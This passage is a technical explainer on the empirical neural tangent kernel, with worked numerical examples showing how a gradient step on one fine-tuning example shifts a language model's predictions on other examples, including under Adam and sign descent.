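# The empirical neural tangent kernel and how one fine-tuning update affects other examples

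## What is the empirical neural tangent kernel, and what question does it answer?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures how strongly a training step on one example changes a neural network's output on another. It compares the gradients of the network's output on the two examples. Each gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the output responds to small changes in the network's parameters. The idea comes from the mathematical theory of very wide networks. Researchers now also use it to study fine-tuning in large language models, where training on one answer shifts the probability of many others, including some that are not in the training data.

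Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, pose the underlying question: after one training step on an updating example x_u, how does the model's prediction on an observed example x_o change?

For example, in one conversation from Ren and Sutherland's experiments, a user asks what will remove cigarette odour from a room. The assistant answers that products exist for this and asks what is going on, and the user asks what the assistant means. In the reply marked as preferred in the dataset, the assistant notes that the user mentioned a cigarette smell and asks what happened. Fine-tuning on that reply raises its probability. They also tracked other continuations of the conversation: a paraphrase of the preferred reply, a reasonable reply marked as less preferred, a remark about next month's game releases (a good reply to some other prompt in the training set), an invented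 sentence about a dancing purple cat, and the preferred reply with its words in random order.

No training example pairs the cigarette prompt with any of these continuations, yet training changed the probabilities of such continuations. On average over 500 prompts, paraphrases became slightly more probable early in training and less probable later. Scrambled replies became less probable throughout. Replies to other training prompts kept becoming more probable, although they did not answer the question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from another.

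This question is narrower than the usual ones in learning theory. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) contrasts it with the study of a randomly initialised model trained to convergence and judged on a whole dataset. He starts with one update and one pair of examples, then adds up the effects of many updates.

### Parameters, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The language models in Ren and Sutherland's experiments have between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Given some text, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if there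 are only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss is a single number that measures how far a prediction is from its target. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The loss is 0.41 if the first of the three tokens above is correct, and 2.41 if the third is. The loss for a whole reply is the sum of the losses of its tokens. An "example" here therefore means a prompt and a reply together, and two replies to the same prompt are two examples.

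A gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry states how fast some quantity changes as that parameter changes. In a step of gradient descent, one computes the gradient of the loss and moves every parameter a small distance in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step usually averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, but the analysis is easier to follow with one example. The model uses the same parameters for every example, so a step that improves its output on x_u will generally change its output on other examples.

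Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model starts from random parameters and learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters, with far less data and a narrower purpose. Ren and Sutherland, for example, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples at a time.

The last term, "kernel", refers in machine learning to a function that takes two inputs and returns a measure of their similarity. One can always write it as an inner product, which takes a list of features for each input, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the results. The sum is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Kernels differ in the features they use.

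### The definition for a model with one output

The eNTK uses gradients as features. Take a model with a single output f(x; θ), and let ∇f(x) stand for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, at their current values. Then

K(x_o, x_u) = ∇f(x_o) · ∇f(x_u)

where the dot is the inner product. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls ∇f(x) the tangent feature vector of the example. A large entry, on Zhao's reading, means that a gradient step which changes the prediction on one example will tend to change the prediction on the other in a related direction.

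These are gradients of the output, not the loss, so the kernel does not depend on the correct answer for x_u. The correct answer affects the update through a separate factor, the residual, which for a squared-error loss is the output minus the target. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, so K becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each token, but the idea is the same.

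A model with two parameters, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. Let each input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let the output be

f(x) = a (x₁ + b x₂)

which is a tiny two-layer network with one hidden unit. The gradient has two entries: x₁ + b x₂ for the parameter a, and a x₂ for the parameter b. Start at a = 1 and b = 0, where the gradient for any input happens to equal the input itself.

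Suppose we update the model on the input (2, 1), with a target of 3. The model outputs 2, so the residual is −1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient step moves a from 1 to 1.2 and b from 0 to 0.1. Because the residual is −1, the predicted change in the output on any other input is the learning rate times the kernel between that input and (2, 1).

| Input | Gradient before the step | Kernel with x_u | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
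|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the updating example | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | +0.70 | +0.72 |
| (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

The input (3, 1) has a gradient in almost the same direction as the updating example's, so the step raises its output too. Its output moves further than the updating example's because its gradient is longer. The gradient of (−1, 2) is perpendicular to the direction of the step, so its output hardly moves. An input of (−2, 0) would have a kernel of −4 with the updating example, so the same step would lower its output by 0.4.

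The last two columns differ slightly because the model multiplies a by b, so its output is not a linear function of the two together. The differences shrink with the square of the learning rate, so they would be a hundred times smaller at a tenth of the learning rate.

Because of that multiplication, the step also changes the kernel, since the gradients depend on a and b and the step changed both. The kernel between (2, 1) and (3, 1) rises from 7 to 7.95. The kernel between (2, 1) and (−1, 2) rises from 0 to 1.2, so these two inputs, which did not influence each other before the step, now do slightly.

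### Infinitely wide networks, where the kernel does not change

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and showed when this drift disappears. They wanted to understand why gradient descent works on neural networks, since it could in principle get stuck in a poor local minimum of the loss as a function of the parameters. Common losses such as squared error are convex as functions of the network's outputs, so they have no local minima worse than the global minimum. The paper showed that one can follow training by tracking the network's outputs, and that the kernel governs how they change.

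For an ordinary network this does not simplify matters much, because the kernel depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training. Their main theorems cover fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The starting parameters are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the weights are scaled in a particular way. In this limit, the starting kernel converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the network's depth, the nonlinearity between its layers and the variance of the starting parameters. The kernel also stays constant throughout training if the nonlinearity is smooth enough and the total training signal stays bounded. The change in each hidden unit shrinks toward zero as the layers widen, but the units together still change the output.

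Theorists call the second half of that result lazy training. If the kernel is constant, training a huge nonlinear network reduces to a classical kernel method, and one calculation at the start is enough to describe the whole run.

Jacot and colleagues also trained finite four-layer networks, of width 500 and width 10,000, on a simple regression task. They used ten random starts for each width and compared the kernel before training with the kernel after 200 steps. It stayed almost fixed at width 10,000 but visibly "inflated" at width 500. Scaling up the kernel has the same effect as scaling up the learning rate by the same factor, and they suggest that this may be why their smaller networks converged in fewer steps. So even in this first paper, the constant kernel is an idealisation that real networks approach as they get wider, and the change at moderate width looked largely like growth.

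### The empirical kernel, and why its stability is in question

The word "empirical" distinguishes the kernel of a finite-width network from the infinite-width kernel. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) uses it for the finite-width kernel, which depends on the network's initialisation and on the training time. Zhao adds that this kernel also depends on the chosen examples and on how one parameterises the network, and that the infinite-width kernel appears only after one takes the limit over random wide networks. In principle, one can compute the empirical kernel for any differentiable network at any moment by taking gradients at the current parameters. The definition makes no assumption about width or random initialisation.

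This is an advantage for fine-tuning. The infinite-width kernel reflects an architecture and a distribution of random starting values, and it contains nothing that a network has learned from data. A pretrained language model's gradients at the cigarette prompt depend on everything it has learned, so the empirical kernel is the relevant one for measuring how close a paraphrase is to the original reply for this particular model.

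The constancy theorem does not apply to a language model during fine-tuning. *Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that the kernel stays constant during training for infinitely wide networks that start from random parameters, but a language model has finite width and starts fine-tuning from pretrained parameters. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), which uses the kernel to choose training data, states this mismatch before turning to measurements. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) tries to address part of it with a stability proof for networks that start from pretrained parameters, though the proof still requires the networks to be sufficiently wide.

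With a small learning rate, the empirical kernel accurately describes the next update, even if the kernel is about to change. Over many updates, those changes can matter. Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 examples in batches of four, which takes 1,250 updates per pass, and they made several passes. A kernel computed before the first update describes the thousandth only if it has not changed in the respects that matter. One could recompute it during training, but for a large language model even one full computation of the kernel takes a great deal of computation. Most explanations of fine-tuning that use the kernel therefore rely on some assumption about its stability.

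Ren and Sutherland accept that a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for language-model fine-tuning, so they assume only that an updating example's relative influence on the various observed examples stays roughly the same. In the two-parameter network above, every kernel entry changes after a single step, but the weaker assumption holds because an update on (2, 1) still affects (3, 1) most and (−1, 2) least.

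## How does an update on one example change the prediction on another?

In the two-parameter network, the predicted change in the output was simply the learning rate times the kernel, because there was only one output and the residual was −1. A language model has a logit for every token, and the quantity of interest is usually a probability. Ren and Sutherland's Proposition 1 gives the general formula for one gradient step:

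Δ log π(x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u) + remainder

Here y_u is the label of the updating example, and π(x_o) is the model's list of probabilities for the observed example. If there are V possible outputs, the left side and the residual G each have V entries, one for each output, and the kernel K and the adaptation matrix A are V × V matrices.

The product is easiest to read from right to left. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of x_u. Multiplying it by −ηK gives the change in the logits of x_o, and multiplying that by A converts it into a change in log-probabilities. The proposition covers a single prediction, such as one token. When the update is on a whole reply, the contributions of its tokens add up.

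### The derivation

Let J(x) be the V × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the V logits on input x with respect to the d parameters.

The derivation starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. Applied to the log-probabilities on x_o, it gives

log π_new(x_o) − log π(x_o) = ∇_θ log π(x_o) (θ_new − θ) + O(‖θ_new − θ‖²)

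The last term stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step's length. Next, substitute the gradient step on x_u for the change in the parameters:

θ_new − θ = −η (∇_θ L(x_u, y_u))ᵀ

The superscript T turns a row into a column so that the two factors can be multiplied. The last step is to apply the chain rule twice, since the parameters affect both the log-probabilities and the loss only through the logits.

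On the observed example, the chain rule gives ∇_θ log π(x_o) = A(x_o) J(x_o), where A is the derivative of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits. To find A, write the log-probability of output i as its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

log π_i = z_i − log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_V)

Raising logit j by a small amount raises the first term by that amount if i = j. It also raises the second term by π_j times that amount, for every i. So A = I − 1πᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and πᵀ is the row of probabilities. With three outputs, this is

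| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π₁ | 1 − π₁ | −π₂ | −π₃ |
| log π₂ | −π₁ | 1 − π₂ | −π₃ |
| log π₃ | −π₁ | −π₂ | 1 − π₃ |

Ren and Sutherland give the same formula in the appendix to their paper, but the matrix they then write out appears to be transposed, with π₁ along the first row instead of down the first column. The matrix in Ren's thesis matches the one above.

On the updating example, the chain rule gives ∇_θ L(x_u, y_u) = Gᵀ J(x_u). Putting the pieces together,

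Δ log π(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) [J(x_o) J(x_u)ᵀ] G(x_u, y_u)

The product in square brackets is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of logit i on x_o and the gradient of logit j on x_u. Each entry is therefore a one-output kernel, as defined earlier, and measures how much a gradient step on logit j of x_u changes logit i of x_o.

The length of the step is η times the length of J(x_u)ᵀG. With cross-entropy and a single correct label, G has length at most √2. The remainder scales with the square of the step length, so it is of order η²‖J(x_u)‖², where ‖J(x_u)‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

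### A worked example with three classes

Suppose training changes only the last layer of a three-class classifier. The earlier layers turn each input into two features, and each logit is a weighted sum of those features, with its own pair of weights. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own weights is the feature list, and its gradient with respect to the other logits' weights is zero. K is therefore the inner product of the two inputs' feature lists, times the identity matrix.

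Let x_u have features (1, 0) and x_o have features (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is 0.8, so K = 0.8 I. The model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on x_u, whose label is class 1, and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) on x_o. The learning rate is 0.1.

For cross-entropy, the residual is the predicted probabilities minus the target:

G = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3)

The entries of G always sum to zero. Gradient descent moves against G, so the step raises the logit of class 1 on x_u and lowers the other two. It lowers the logit of class 2 more because the model had wrongly given that class the most probability. If the model had already given class 1 a probability of 0.99, every entry of G would be at most 0.01 in size, and the step would hardly change anything, however large the kernel. The loss function enters the formula only through G. A loss that penalises an answer reverses the direction of G,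 which causes what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

Multiplying G by −ηK, which here is −0.08 I, gives the change in the logits of x_o:

(+0.064, −0.040, −0.024)

These are not yet changes in log-probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit would leave the probabilities as they were. A removes that common part by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x_o. Ren calls it a centering operator for this reason. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.064 − 0.6 × 0.040 − 0.3 × 0.024 = −0.0248, and subtracting it gives

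Δ log π(x_o) ≈ (+0.089, −0.015, +0.001)

Class 3's probability rises very slightly even though its logit fell, because the probability-weighted average of the logits fell by more. Recomputing the softmax from the new logits gives probabilities of about (0.109, 0.591, 0.300), so class 1 has gained nearly a percentage point, almost all of it from class 2. The transposed matrix would have left the logit changes of (+0.064, −0.040, −0.024) unchanged and so predicted a fall for class 3.

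The effect of A depends on how confident the model already is. Suppose the prediction on x_o had been (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with the same features. The logits would change by the same amounts, but the log-probability of class 1 would rise by only about 0.010, because it is already near its maximum. The log-probabilities of the other two classes would fall by 0.094 and 0.078.

This calculation does not use the correct label of x_o. The label of x_u determines the direction of the change, so if x_o belongs to class 2, the update has made the model worse on it. When the kernel between two examples with different labels is large, training on one tends to move the model's prediction on the other toward the first example's label.

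### Strength and direction

We now change only the features of x_o. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K, is the usual way to summarize the kernel as one number.

| Features of x_o | Kernel K | Frobenius norm | Predicted Δ log π(x_o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 I | 1.39 | (+0.089, −0.015, +0.001) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 I | 1.39 | (−0.089, +0.015, −0.001) |

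With features (0, 1), no trained weight matters to both examples, so the update has no effect. With features (−0.8, 0.6), the effect is the opposite of that in the first row, so learning class 1 on x_u makes class 1 less probable on x_o. The norm is the same as in the first row because squaring the entries removes their signs. It measures the strength of the possible influence but not its direction.

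Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland say that an update on x_u "likely" influences the prediction on x_o more when the norm is larger. Their appendix adds that the norm is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, "and vice versa". But opposed gradients also produce a large norm, as the last row shows, so a large norm does not imply similar directions. For language models, they measure the strength and sign of the influence separately. Opposed pairs also occur among real training examples. Ren describes joint work led by Shangmin Guo that classifies pairs as interchangeable, orthogonal or contradictory. In a contradictory pair, learning either example lowers the model's confidence on the other.

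The norm of K gives only an upper limit on the strength of the effect. The logits change by at most η times the norm of K times the length of G, and the change can be much smaller. For example, if the model's only trainable parameter adds the same amount to all three logits, all nine entries of K are equal. If each entry is 0.46, the Frobenius norm is again about 1.39. But each entry of KG is 0.46 times the sum of the entries of G, which is zero, so the update does not change the logits. When training changes the whole network, K generally has nonzero entries off the diagonal as well, and predicting which outputs will rise requires both the full matrix and G.

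### When the remainder matters, and what happens over many steps

The first-order prediction in the example was off by about 0.0005 in each log-probability. At a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the formula predicts changes of (+0.888, −0.152, +0.008), but the actual changes are (+0.829, −0.211, −0.051), so the prediction for class 3 has the wrong sign. The logits here are an exactly linear function of the trained weights, so the whole error comes from the curvature of softmax. In a deep network, the logits are also nonlinear in the parameters, which adds a second source of error.

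A small learning rate alone does not make the remainder negligible, because the bound also depends on the size of the gradients. Ren and Sutherland used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in some language-model runs, but small changes across a language model's very large number of parameters can add up. Training software often limits the size of each step by clipping gradients that exceed a set length. Ren argues that with a fairly small learning rate the first-order term dominates during one step or a short stretch of training, but he accepts that higher-order terms can be important over the long run.

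None of this requires the kernel to stay constant. A, K and G all take their values at the current parameters, and Ren states that the equations hold without any assumption about stability. One can apply the formula at each step and add up the results:

total change in log π(x_o) = −η (A₁K₁G₁ + A₂K₂G₂ + … + A_T K_T G_T) + T remainders

The sum is still valid if the kernel changes completely during training, as long as each step uses the current kernel. Each step's remainder is of order η², but the remainders accumulate. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed for the same amount of training, so the total error falls in proportion to η rather than η².

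The stability assumption is needed only to reason about later steps from an earlier kernel, for instance to predict that further training on a reply will keep raising the probability of its paraphrase. A and G also change during training, but this is much less of a problem because, with cross-entropy, both can be computed from the model's predictions and the label without parameter gradients. Even if the kernel were constant, the influence would change, since G shrinks as the model learns x_u.

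### What changes under Adam

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but practitioners usually train language models with the Adam optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. A parameter with small but consistent gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients.

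For any small step, whatever the optimiser, the log-probabilities on x_o still change by approximately A(x_o) J(x_o) (θ_new − θ). However, we can no longer substitute −η J(x_u)ᵀG for θ_new − θ.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) shows that, early in training, Adam behaves approximately like sign gradient descent (SignGD) if the learning rate is small, because the parameters then barely move over the period that Adam's running averages cover. SignGD moves every parameter by exactly η, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. The similarity is easiest to see at the first step, when both averages contain only the current gradient g. Adam then divides g by its absolute value, which gives +1 or −1, apart from the effect of a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

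Consider a model with a single output f, trained on one example at a time. The gradient of the loss is the residual G times ∇f(x_u), and the sign of a product is the product of the signs. The step is therefore

θ_new − θ = −η sign(G) sign(∇f(x_u))

where the second sign applies to each parameter separately. Substituting this into the Taylor expansion gives

Δf(x_o) ≈ −η sign(G) K_sign(x_o, x_u), with K_sign(x_o, x_u) = ∇f(x_o) · sign(∇f(x_u))

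So far, the result holds for one step at the current parameters, like Proposition 1. Malladi and colleagues then assume that the gradients stay approximately as they were before fine-tuning. This is the constant-kernel assumption again, and it lets them use the same kernel at every step. Their formal theorem covers networks whose width goes to infinity and uses a smoothed version of the sign function.

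The two-parameter network shows how much the sign can matter. At its starting point, the gradient on each input equals the input itself.

| Updating example | Observed example | Ordinary kernel | Sign-based kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Under SignGD, the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 2) influence each other even though their gradients are perpendicular. This influence is not symmetric, whereas the ordinary kernel with one output always is. In this example, an update that raises the output on (2, 1) also raises the output on (−1, 2), but an update that raises the output on (−1, 2) lowers the output on (2, 1).

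SignGD also keeps only the sign of the residual, so an example that the model has nearly learned produces as large a step as one it gets badly wrong. An argument that influence fades because G shrinks therefore does not directly apply to SignGD.

Under SignGD, the separation into a kernel and a residual also depends on having one output and one example per step. With several logits or a batch of examples, the loss gradient is a sum, and the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. Suppose one example in a batch contributes +2 to a parameter's gradient and another contributes −1. Under plain gradient descent the contributions add, so one can compute each example's influence separately and average the results. Under SignGD, only the sign of the total matters, and it is positive with or without the second example, so the parameter moves exactly as it would have without that example.

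Malladi and colleagues assume a batch of one for simplicity. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, point out that a derivation for this case is not equivalent to the general one. They analyse very wide networks trained with Adam and similar optimisers on general batches. They find that a kernel regime still exists, in the sense that one can follow training by tracking the network's outputs alone, but the equation for the outputs is no longer linear. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) slightly modifies Adam by replacing the running average of squared gradients with its expected value, and constructs a kernel that keeps both the momentum and the adaptive step sizes.

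Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, separately with SignGD and Adam on 14 classification tasks. With 16 training examples per class, SignGD reached 87.6% accuracy on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 88.3% for Adam, and 62.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 56.8% for Adam. These results are close enough to make SignGD a plausible approximation of Adam for short runs, but similar accuracy does not show that the two methods change the same predictions during training.

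In a much longer pretraining run (a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens), *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found that sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the gap between plain gradient descent with momentum and Adam. So most of Adam's advantage seems to come from something it shares with sign descent, although Adam matched sign descent's performance with three quarters of the training budget.

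The sign-based kernel is also difficult to use as a predictor because it is asymmetric, and standard kernel methods expect a symmetric kernel. Malladi and colleagues therefore tested a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients, although their theorem supports only the asymmetric one. The two performed about equally on most tasks, but on a task of sorting questions into six types, with 64 examples per class, the asymmetric kernel reached only 21% accuracy, compared with 82% for the symmetric one. The researchers suggest that the asymmetric kernel may sometimes do worse because of the non-standard method they needed to fit it.

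The restriction to early training is the more serious limit for fine-tuning. As training goes on, each Adam update depends on gradients from earlier batches as well as the current one, so the step can no longer be attributed to a single example. Malladi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results describe longer training. Their runs took about 1,000 steps for a two-class task with 16 examples per class, while a single pass in Ren and Sutherland's experiments took 1,250 steps. Researchers still use the asymmetric kernel as a stand-in. *NIRVANA* (2025), a method for shrinking language models by removing parts of them, uses it on the grounds that an exact analysis of Adam is more complicated.

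## What makes two examples similar from the model's point of view?

The three-class example above had one prediction per input, but a reply is a sequence of predictions. Ren and Sutherland extend the formula by treating the prompt and the reply together as the input. They can do this because of two standard features of language-model training. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a reply from the prompt and the actual earlier tokens of that reply, not from tokens it has generated itself. A causal mask inside the model stops each prediction from using later tokens. One pass over a reply of L tokens therefore gives L lists of logits, one for each position, and the change at position m of the observed reply is

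Δ log π_m(x_o) ≈ −η A_m(x_o) (K_m1 G_1 + K_m2 G_2 + … + K_mL G_L)

The subscripts here count positions in a reply, not training steps. G_1 is the residual at the first position of the updating reply, and K_m1 is the V × V kernel between that position and position m of the observed reply. If the updating reply has 20 tokens and the observed reply has 15, the full kernel has 300 such matrices. The change in the observed reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probability changes for the tokens that actually appear in it.

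Because the kernel now depends on the replies as well as the prompts, it can compare two replies to the same prompt. In the cigarette conversation, the preferred reply begins "You mentioned something", and one of the paraphrases begins "You brought up the issue". Suppose each word is one token. At the first position, the two replies have the same context and the same target, so training on one directly trains the other. At the second position, the context is still the same, but the update raises the probability of "mentioned" and takes probability from the alternatives, which include "brought". After that, the contexts differ, and the effect depends on how similar the gradients are. A paraphrase can therefore lose probability at the word where it diverges and gain probability later.

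### Features and feature gradients

A language model computes its logits in two stages. Most of the network turns the context into a list of numbers, the final-layer features φ. The output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the features into logits, Wφ. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, use this structure to split the kernel of a classifier into two parts. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, does the same for language models that generate text:

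K(x_o, x_u) = (φ(x_o) · φ(x_u)) I + W M(x_o, x_u) Wᵀ

The first term, the representation part, comes from the parameters in W. It has the same form as the whole kernel in the three-class example, where only the last layer was trainable. The second term, the gradient part, comes from all the other parameters. The matrix M contains the inner products between the gradients of the features on x_o and those on x_u, and multiplying by W on both sides converts these into effects on logits.

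Some fine-tuning methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), can leave W unchanged. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If none are added to W, there is no representation part. The split also assumes that W shares no weights with the rest of the network. Some models reuse W to encode their input tokens, which adds cross terms.

The representation part is a single number for each pair of contexts, so it changes the logits on every observed example in proportion to the same list, −G, and only the size and sign of the change can vary. The gradient part is a full matrix, so it can raise the logits of different tokens in different contexts.

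Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "smell", "odour" and "games". The model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on x_u, where the correct token is "smell". Let their rows in W be (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), so that "smell" and "odour" have similar rows. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the feature inner product be 1 and M be the identity matrix. Per unit of learning rate, the logits on x_o change as follows:

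| Token | From the representation part | From the gradient part |
|---|---|---|
| smell | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| odour | −0.30 | +0.42 |
| games | −0.30 | −0.66 |

The representation part lowers "odour" and "games" by the same amount, because both are wrong answers and the model gave them the same probability. The gradient part raises "odour" along with "smell", because their rows in W are similar.

Tomihari proves a general version of the first result. If the inner product of the features is positive, the representation part raises the log-probability of the updating token more than that of any other token, whatever the observed context is. This is because the updating token has the only positive entry in −G, multiplying by the positive inner product does not change which entry is largest, and A only subtracts the same amount from every entry. On its own, the representation part of an update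 on "smell" would therefore favour "smell" even in a conversation about game releases.

How much an update on one example would affect another depends on how similar their features are. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity of features between prompts, which is the inner product of their feature vectors after each is scaled to length 1. He used 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and rated replies, and models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

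| Model | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.606 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.042 |

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines very close to zero, so these features are strongly aligned. No pair had a negative cosine, as the proof requires. In Pythia, most pairs of prompts have cosines between about 0.5 and 0.7, so apart from differences in the length of the feature vectors, the representation part gives nearly the same influence to a related prompt as to an unrelated one. The argument is weaker for Qwen, where the cosines vary much more and some are close to zero. The features also all come from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Features from the middle of different replies may be less similar.

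The representation part of the kernel can still be useful when cosines are high. Tomihari and Sato examined RoBERTa-base on CommitmentBank, a small text-classification task, where the pretrained features had a cosine similarity of 0.997. They used each part of the kernel alone to predict labels with kernel regression. The representation part had a rank of 18, meaning it distinguished the data along only 18 independent directions, while the gradient part had a rank of 608. The representation part still reached 79.2% test accuracy, close to the gradient part's 79.8%. Kernel regression can cancel out what all the examples have in common and use the small differences that remain. A single gradient step on one example cannot do this, so it affects every example with aligned features.

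The balance between the two parts also depends on the size of W. W appears twice in the gradient part and not at all in the representation part, so doubling it quadruples only the gradient part. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning on CommitmentBank, the gradient part's contribution to the change in logits was about 20% as large as the total change. When Tomihari and Sato trained the classifier layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, that layer's weights became about 26 times larger. The gradient part then accounted for practically all of the change, and its test accuracy in kernel regression rose to 86.3%. Neither proportion applies directly to a language model, which starts fine-tuning with an output matrix from pretraining instead of a new classifier layer.

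### Is it similarity of meaning?

The kernel's definition does not refer to what a text means. Ren and Sutherland studied the role of meaning indirectly, by fine-tuning on one type of reply at a time and tracking the probabilities of the other types. Some of these replies were ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and less preferred replies. All the ChatGPT-written replies strongly influenced one another, however different their meanings were. Training on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a reply even influenced other ChatGPT-written replies more than it influenced the original. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the idioms and phrases ChatGPT often uses may act as a fingerprint.

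They also compared two kinds of rephrasing. They asked ChatGPT either to keep the meaning and use different words, or to keep the format and change the meaning as much as possible. During fine-tuning on the preferred replies, the versions that kept the format usually had the higher probability, so they suggest that the model may be more sensitive to format than to meaning.

This evidence is weak because it concerns the level of the probabilities, and a reply can be more probable for reasons unrelated to the update. For instance, longer replies tend to have lower log-probabilities because each token adds a negative term. In the cigarette example, the format-keeping version has 10 words and the meaning-keeping version has 16. ChatGPT also did not always follow the instructions. Its format-keeping version in that example, "Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier?", keeps much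 of the meaning and changes the sentence structure.

Another of Ren and Sutherland's comparisons suggests the opposite. They tracked the same types of reply for test prompts, which the model never saw in training. If the curves for a type of reply differ greatly between training and test prompts, training on the replies to the training prompts probably influenced that type. They judged the difference to be larger for rephrasings that keep the meaning than for those that keep the format, although they compared the curves only by eye.

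All of these observations are inferred from changes in probability over many updates. These changes also depend on the residuals, the adaptation matrix and the competition between replies for probability, so they are not measurements of the kernel.

Other researchers have compared gradients directly, though they use gradients of the loss and not of the logits. The two are closely related. For single predictions,

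∇L(x_o) · ∇L(x_u) = G(x_o)ᵀ K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u)

and for whole replies one adds up such terms over all pairs of positions. *Select or Project?* (2026), which evaluates ways of compressing these gradients, describes the inner product as the first-order effect of a training step on the test loss. A positive value means that training on x_u lowers the loss on x_o.

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the task and the answer format of fine-tuning examples independently. Pairs of benchmarks that shared an answer format had gradient cosines near 0.4, after a correction for measurement noise. When the same benchmarks appeared in different classes of answer format, the cosines were near zero. Pairs with a shared format had the higher cosines from the earliest pretraining checkpoints through post-training, and across model sizes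 and families. They also found that LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting training data, had picked a disproportionate number of examples in the target's own answer format for each of several target tasks.

This is much stronger evidence than the probability curves that format matters, because the design separates format from task. It still does not isolate the kernel, because the inner product between loss gradients also depends on the residuals of both examples. If the model does not yet answer consistently in one format, updates on two multiple-choice examples will both move probability toward the same few answer letters. Their loss gradients may then align partly because their residuals are similar.

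Meaning does seem to matter in some settings. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) transformed 1,000 educational web texts in ways that change the wording but keep the meaning, such as translation, and compared their gradients over all parameters with those of unrelated English documents. As models become more capable, documents with the same meaning produce more similar gradients, so they act more like exact duplicates in training. The difference from Kim and colleagues' result may come from the text the model has to predict, since a short benchmark answer is largely format, while a full document contains much more content.

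### What the leading eigenvectors correspond to

Comparing pairs requires someone to decide in advance which kinds of similarity to test. Instead, one can compute the kernel between all pairs in a set of examples and find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. For one output, each eigenvector assigns a number to every example. If the residuals across the examples follow the pattern of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a gradient step on all of them with learning rate η changes the outputs by −ηλ times that pattern. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the patterns that training can change fastest.

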